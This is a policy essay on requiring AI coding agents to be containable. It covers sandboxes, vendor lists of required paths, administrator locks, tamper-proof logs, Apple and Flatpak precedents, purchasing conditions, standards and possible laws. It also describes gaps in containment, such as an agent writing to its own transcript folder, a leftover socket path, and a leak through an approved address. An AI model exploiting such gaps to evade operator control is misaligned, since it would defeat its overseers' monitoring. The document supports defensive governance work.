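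That example also shows the restrictions a strict operator might place on a program. The sandbox runs on gVisor, without administrator rights or credentials for the cluster. Its main file system is read-only, and it has fixed limits on memory, processing power and temporary storage. Podala Narasimha intends it for model-written code, which usually needs very little, but a whole agent program might need more. OpenCode 1.15.0, for example, would need a writable settings folder, and an agent's own nested sandbox might not start.

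The operator can add a writable folder or relax a setting, and can record the change in a standard way using the `Sandbox` object. But the operator still has to find out which changes each agent needs.

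## Proposals to require that agents be containable

In January 2026, NIST (2026) asked vendors, operators and researchers how to limit and monitor what agents can reach, and said it would use the answers in voluntary guidelines. It received over 80 substantive comments. According to the Technology Policy Institute's summary, *Securing AI Agent Systems*, commenters most often recommended minimal privileges, isolation and controls that act while the agent is running. The search company Perplexity and the security firm CrowdStrike were among those who wanted at least one layer of fixed rules outside the model.

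Operators can follow this advice only if the agent works in isolation, and few documents ask vendors to ensure that it does. The clearest official request is in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) wrote with its counterparts in the other Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand). The agencies ask developers and vendors to build in "fail-safe defaults and containment mechanisms" and to log an agent's actions by default. They also tell operators to isolate agents, and suggest that developers read that advice "to ensure their agentic AI applications can implement these best practices". This comes close to asking for containability, but it is only advice and leaves the details to developers.

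In its answer to NIST, Anthropic (2026) recommended sandboxes, minimal credentials and *state isolation*, which keeps one session's memory from leaking into or corrupting another's. It argued that the agent program and its environment, more than the model, determine how much damage a failure can do. But it warned NIST against prescribing particular designs.

Users have made narrower requests. In *Support for XDG Base Directory specification*, for example, a Cursor user asked for separate configuration and data folders, mainly to avoid clutter. No single document asks for everything that would make an agent easy to confine, but six elements appear in these requests or in existing products:

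| Element | Who has asked for it | Where a product provides it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| State files that an operator can move, and that the vendor separates by kind | Users of Cursor and OpenCode | Relocation settings in Claude Code, Codex and Copilot CLI; separate folders in OpenCode |
| A published list of required paths and domains | A Cursor user, for system calls | Anthropic's list for Claude Code |
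| An inner sandbox that yields to an outer one | A user of the Codex plugin for Claude Code | Codex's `external-sandbox` policy |
| Refusal to run when a required protection is missing | The Five Eyes agencies, as fail-safe defaults | Claude Code's `failIfUnavailable` setting |
| Administrator locks | The Five Eyes agencies, as limits that agents can't override | Managed settings in Claude Code, Codex and Copilot |
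| Logs that outsiders can read | The Five Eyes agencies, as logging by default | Cowork's exported event logs |

A setting that moves an agent's state files is much less useful if it leaves one behind. In August 2026, a user who ran Cursor's command-line agent in a Mac sandbox reported in *Cursor-agent (sandboxed)* that `CURSOR_DATA_DIR` moved most of the state but left one socket, a file through which programs communicate, in `/tmp/.cursor`. The run finished only when the sandbox allowed that folder too. According to the reply, macOS limits a socket's path to about 104 bytes, so the agent falls back to a short path if the chosen folder's path is too long. The workaround, which an outsider would have had trouble guessing, was to choose a folder with a shorter path.

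Outsiders have nevertheless done a lot of this investigation. NCC Group, a security consultancy, reproduced the Seatbelt profile for Claude Code in an appendix to its paper on coding agents. The profile takes up about 20 of the paper's 50 pages. Agent Safehouse, an open-source project that confines agents on Macs, examined Claude Code's files and version history in its *Claude Code -- Sandbox Analysis Report*. Each has to recheck its findings when the vendor changes the product.

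The Five Eyes agencies want an agent to stop and ask a person when a situation is uncertain, but also to keep partly working when some of its functions fail. When its sandbox won't start, an agent can't both stop a function and keep it running. Cowork's local sessions divide the functions sensibly by stopping only shell commands when the virtual machine fails.

Administrator locks usually depend on the vendor's own code. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes an alternative called Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), released as an early preview in June. The agent's developer sets its limits, and Windows enforces them. Companies can use Intune, Microsoft's device management service, to require this isolation and add file rules. In one version the agent runs under its own user account, so its actions can be told apart from the user's in the records. GitHub's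 Copilot CLI uses a lighter version for the code it runs. The vendor still has to build MXC support into the agent, but the operator no longer has to trust the agent to apply the limits.

Anthropic lets administrators use device management to restrict which folders Cowork can open. Within those folders, access can be read-only, full, or full except for deleting files.

The Five Eyes agencies recommend isolating agents "with no write access to logs", so that a compromised agent can't erase the evidence. Claude Code's transcripts don't meet this recommendation, because the agent program has to write to the folder they are in. In July, ASD (2026) also recommended live monitoring and a way to halt an agent. There is little agreement yet on what an agent's logs should contain. The non-profit Partnership on AI and the software company Splunk both told NIST that standards for agent logs were underdeveloped.

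### Precedents from app distribution

Since June 2012, Apple has required new apps in the Mac App Store to use its sandbox. Developers list the resources an app needs, such as the camera or the downloads folder, as *entitlements*, and macOS limits the app to those. Apple's *App Sandbox* confirms that the rule still applies.

Apple checks compliance in two stages. Its software rejects any upload that doesn't have the sandbox turned on, as the developer Denis Steinhorst reported in *Unable to submit my macOS window‑manager app*, and human reviewers judge the rest. In early advice to developers, Apple said it would consider temporary exceptions case by case if the developer justified them in writing.

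Sourcetree, a program for managing Git projects, is the closest precedent for a coding agent. Atlassian's *Between a rock and a hard place* (2012) explains why the company stopped updating it in Apple's Mac App Store. Apple's sandbox gave each app a private home directory, so Sourcetree couldn't find the user's SSH keys or Git settings. It could open only folders the user had picked, and it lost access to most of them at every restart. One of its main features, a list showing the status of all the user's projects, needed that access. Apple's migration tool could move existing settings into the private directory but not copy them, so when Atlassian tried it with the SSH settings, Sourcetree worked but the files were gone from their original location.

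Atlassian still called sandboxing a good idea, but complained that Apple had designed the limits for apps that open and edit documents. *Fix The Sandbox* (2012), a post on the developer Marco Arment's blog, proposed that if an app Apple had already approved couldn't do something reasonable in the sandbox, Apple should treat this as a bug and add an entitlement.

Apple postponed the deadline from March to June 2012 and fixed a fault that stopped Sourcetree from cancelling its own tasks. Just after Atlassian published its post, Apple documented a way for apps to regain access to folders after a restart.

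Other programs couldn't comply because their purpose was to act on the rest of the computer. TextExpander, which replaces typed abbreviations with longer text, has to observe keystrokes everywhere on the Mac, according to *TextExpander 4 Leaves Mac App Store* (2012). MacStories reported a similar problem for Keyboard Maestro and CoverSutra, two utilities that work in the background. It also reported that existing apps could stay in the store but would receive only bug fixes. PopClip, which works on text selected in other apps, stayed on those terms and later left because it couldn't add features.

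The exemption for older apps caused resentment. An Apple engineer told Steinhorst that a sandboxed app can't use the functions that control other apps' windows, and that some apps from before the rule might still be unsandboxed. Steinhorst replied that this gave existing window managers almost a monopoly. An early complaint, *Sandboxing and the Mac App Store*, pointed out that most of Apple's own apps weren't sandboxed either.

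Under the rule, developers had to give Apple a list of the access each new app in its store needed. Few agent vendors publish such a list. It is unclear how much safer the rule made users, because none of these accounts gives the number of attacks it prevented, and developers could move programs that needed the widest access outside the store, where Apple recommended sandboxing but did not require it. At least one well-known program, the text editor BBEdit, returned to the store in April 2019, according to *Posts Tagged “Sandboxing”*, an index of blog posts.

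Flatpak, a packaging system for Linux desktop programs, is more permissive. Each package lists the permissions it requests, which can include access to the whole home directory, and users can change them. According to *Maratona Linux a tale of upgrading from Ubuntu 20.04 to 22.04* (2025), programs have to follow shared desktop conventions to work properly with Flatpak. Developers often publish through the Flathub repository but can use any other. Flatpak shows users what a program can access but doesn't force its developer to reduce that access. A program that would have to leave Apple's store can often still be distributed through Flatpak by requesting broad permissions.

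Neither precedent transfers easily to coding agents. People can install a terminal agent without an app store, so a store's rule would not cover it. These agents also need much of what Sourcetree needed, including the user's Git settings and access to whole project folders. A rule that copied Apple's original limits would probably drive them out too.

### Purchasing conditions

A large customer can refuse to buy an agent that doesn't run within the limits the customer sets. The Five Eyes agencies suggest that operators consult the agencies' design advice when choosing agents, and a separate guide from ASD (2026) includes questions for security teams to ask AI vendors.

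Customers would check compliance themselves. They could test the agent in their own containers, with the firewalls and read-only folders they plan to use, and test it again after updates. This would show whether the product works where they will run it, but each customer would have to repeat the work, and the result might not apply to anyone else's setup.

Anthropic told NIST that market incentives generally favour security, because large and regulated companies want guarantees before they trust agents with sensitive work. Cowork is some evidence for this, since Anthropic offered event logs when corporate security teams complained. However, Anthropic also told NIST that developers who connect agents to outside tools currently have an incentive to ship fast and connect broadly.

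*Apples and Oranges* (2015) gives a reason to doubt that buyers will reward restraint. Even technically sophisticated users find it extremely hard to judge whether a program has kept its privileges to a minimum. The paper's example is a browser extension that translates a page when the user asks. One easy way to build it is to monitor every page the user visits, and a buyer who tests only the translation wouldn't notice the monitoring.

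Purchasing conditions also do little for people who can't negotiate, such as a programmer who installs a free AI agent on a laptop. These users might benefit if a vendor includes a change made for a large customer in every version, but the vendor could instead limit the change to its enterprise product.

### Voluntary standards and conformity tests

Most of the industry prefers a voluntary approach. Trade associations asked NIST for voluntary guidance based on risk, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that industry groups also asked for reference implementations, which are working examples that developers can copy. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that commenters wanted the government to offer guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

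A standard is of limited use to buyers unless agents can be tested against it. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a method that testers could adapt, which checks whether a coding agent needs the permissions that a rule in a code repository requests for it. The method runs the agent's task in a sandbox that grants every requested permission, then in sandboxes that each leave some out, and compares the results. If the agent still completes the task without a permission, that permission probably wasn't needed.

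A tester could treat a vendor's list of required paths and domains the same way. Each test would need several runs, because models don't behave identically every time, and would have to cover a wide range of tasks, because an entry that looks unnecessary might serve a feature that people rarely use.

A more basic limit is that such a test can only show what access the program needs as its developers built it. Claude Code's folder in the home directory would pass because the program has to write there, even though the folder mixes settings with credentials and transcripts. *Apples and Oranges* points out more generally that the obvious way to build a feature may need far more access than another way would. A standard that also covered how vendors separate their files would need someone to inspect the design.

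Prasakis did not count workarounds when scoring sandboxes, and the same rule would suit agents. It would stop a vendor from claiming credit for a fix that a user had found on a forum. However, a vendor testing its own agent would have the same conflict of interest as Prasakis.

Volunteers could do the testing instead of a laboratory. At ArchWiki, the documentation site for Arch Linux, volunteers keep a public list of how programs follow the XDG specification, often with the version or code change that added support. For example, the list shows that ccache, a tool that speeds up software builds, replaced its single folder with separate ones for cache and settings in version 4.0. Such a list costs little to maintain, and anyone can correct it. But vendors can ignore it, and checking where a program puts its files is much easier than checking whether a sandbox contains an agent.

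The Agentic AI Foundation has published OpenSandbox's interface as machine-readable OpenAPI specifications, so automated conformity tests should be fairly easy to write. These tests would check how an agent requests a sandbox, but not whether the agent program can run in one.

### Statutory duties

The Technology Policy Institute's summary mentions no call for a law requiring agents to be containable. CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, argued that overly prescriptive or blanket rules could hold back useful agents "without meaningfully improving privacy and security outcomes".

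Unlike the other routes, a law could nevertheless protect customers too small to negotiate and stop a vendor from dropping the commitment in its next release. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act suggests how authorities would check compliance. Under that act, manufacturers assess the risks of their own products, and authorities can investigate afterwards.

The authority would need a requirement precise enough to test. No agent can run with every file and connection blocked, so a duty to "run within the operator's limits" would have to specify which limits. Technical standards are meant to settle such details, and a lack of them has already helped delay the AI Act's high-risk rules. A duty to publish an accurate list of the file paths and domains the agent uses would be easier to enforce, because an inspector could compare the list with what the program does.

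The Center for a New American Security, a research institute, warned in its *Agent Security RFI* that without mature frameworks, the adoption of agents will either stall or continue unchecked until a serious breach forces a disruptive correction. Though this is a forecast, it is a good reason to work out the technical requirements before a legislature has to write them in a hurry.

### Objections and replies

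**A virtual machine may make the vendor's help unnecessary.** Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, told NIST that it prefers virtual machines to containers because containers share the host's kernel. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes show that outsiders can run an unmodified agent in a microVM. The agent's built-in sandbox is also more likely to start there than in a container.

But the agent still needs its login, settings and network connections, and someone has to find out what they are. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* describes a tool that runs a whole agent inside Anthropic's sandbox runtime, with separate instructions for Codex and for Goose, another open-source agent. Using a virtual machine wouldn't remove the need to find these out. A virtual machine also didn't prevent the leak through an approved address in Cowork, and it can hide the agent from a company's monitoring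 software.

The containment an agent needs also depends on its use. In *Sandboxing and AI*, the security engineer akingscote (2026) says ready-made sandboxes may be enough for local coding agents, but wants several nested layers with monitoring throughout for tests of an AI's hacking skills. Virtual machines work well for nesting sandboxes but do little to solve problems with files, logins and network access.

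Vendors often know best what their products need, as the length limit on Cursor's socket path shows. Apple's first sandbox rules are an example of what can go wrong when someone sets limits without that knowledge. This is a strong argument for having vendors, rather than outsiders, write and publish the list of required paths.

However, only the operator has the information to choose the boundary, because a vendor doesn't know which of the operator's files are confidential or which servers are critical. Anthropic told NIST that no single setting is correct and that the boundary should be chosen deliberately to match what the agent can reach.

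**Tight limits may push users to switch protection off.** The Antigravity user who switched to full access is one example, and most of the people in Prasakis's survey who had given up on sandboxes said they took too much effort. Atlassian left Apple's store partly because competitors outside it could offer a smoother product.

Some teams loosen the limits instead of removing them. In *Restricting Claude Code's sandbox configuration*, the software company makandra forbids commands from running outside the sandbox and blocks reading in the home directory. It then allows reading in the project and six other locations, including `~/.claude`, and lets commands use all local sockets so that they can reach the database. This is weaker than the strictest setting but much stronger than no sandbox.

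The objection is serious for rules that only tighten limits, but weaker against requiring containability, which should make the same limits less disruptive. Claude Code's own sandbox greatly reduced approval prompts, so a boundary can save users effort if the product works well inside it. An administrator lock would stop people from turning the protection off, but they may switch to another agent if the locked one fails too often.

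**A containability requirement would burden small open-source projects.** ACT, a trade association for app developers, urged NIST not to assume that every developer has the resources of a very large company, because that assumption could shut out small developers. OpenClaw's experience shows how much help a project may need, and most small projects can't expect as much. According to Petri's *How Microsoft Execution Containers Define Boundaries for AI Agents*, OpenClaw's creator approached Microsoft informally, and Microsoft then helped build a Windows app that runs within MXC's limits.

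Some elements take much more work than others, though. Publishing a list of paths takes some work at each release, but connecting to several companies' device management systems takes far more. OpenCode, an open-source project, already separates its files better than Claude Code or Codex does. Tools like MXC could reduce the work, because the operating system enforces the restrictions and developers don't have to build their own sandbox. Lawmakers could also exempt free projects, as the AI Act does for many suppliers of open-source components. But an exemption would also cover OpenClaw, which has access to its users' email and other accounts and may need containment more than most commercial products.

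**Products may change faster than a standard can.** Anthropic told NIST that rules for particular products are harder to write from outside than tests of models. It said NIST should attempt such rules only if it can keep pace with the products and explain what the rules would add. Changes to existing products support this concern. OpenAI replaced Codex's Linux sandbox in early 2026 and had to revise the new one several times within weeks, and Anthropic has moved Cowork's agent loop twice. A standard that specified bubblewrap, or required the agent loop to be inside the virtual machine, would soon have been out of date.

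Requirements that leave the method open can last longer. Apple has kept its basic rule since 2012 while changing what it allows. *Fix The Sandbox* called the list of entitlements "pretty short" at the time, and Apple's documentation now lists about twenty. Microsoft plans to add microVMs and Linux containers to MXC under the same policy system, so a company could keep its rules when the isolation method changes. Similarly, a requirement that vendors keep an accurate list of required paths could still work after an agent starts storing its files elsewhere, as long as the vendor updated the list with each release.
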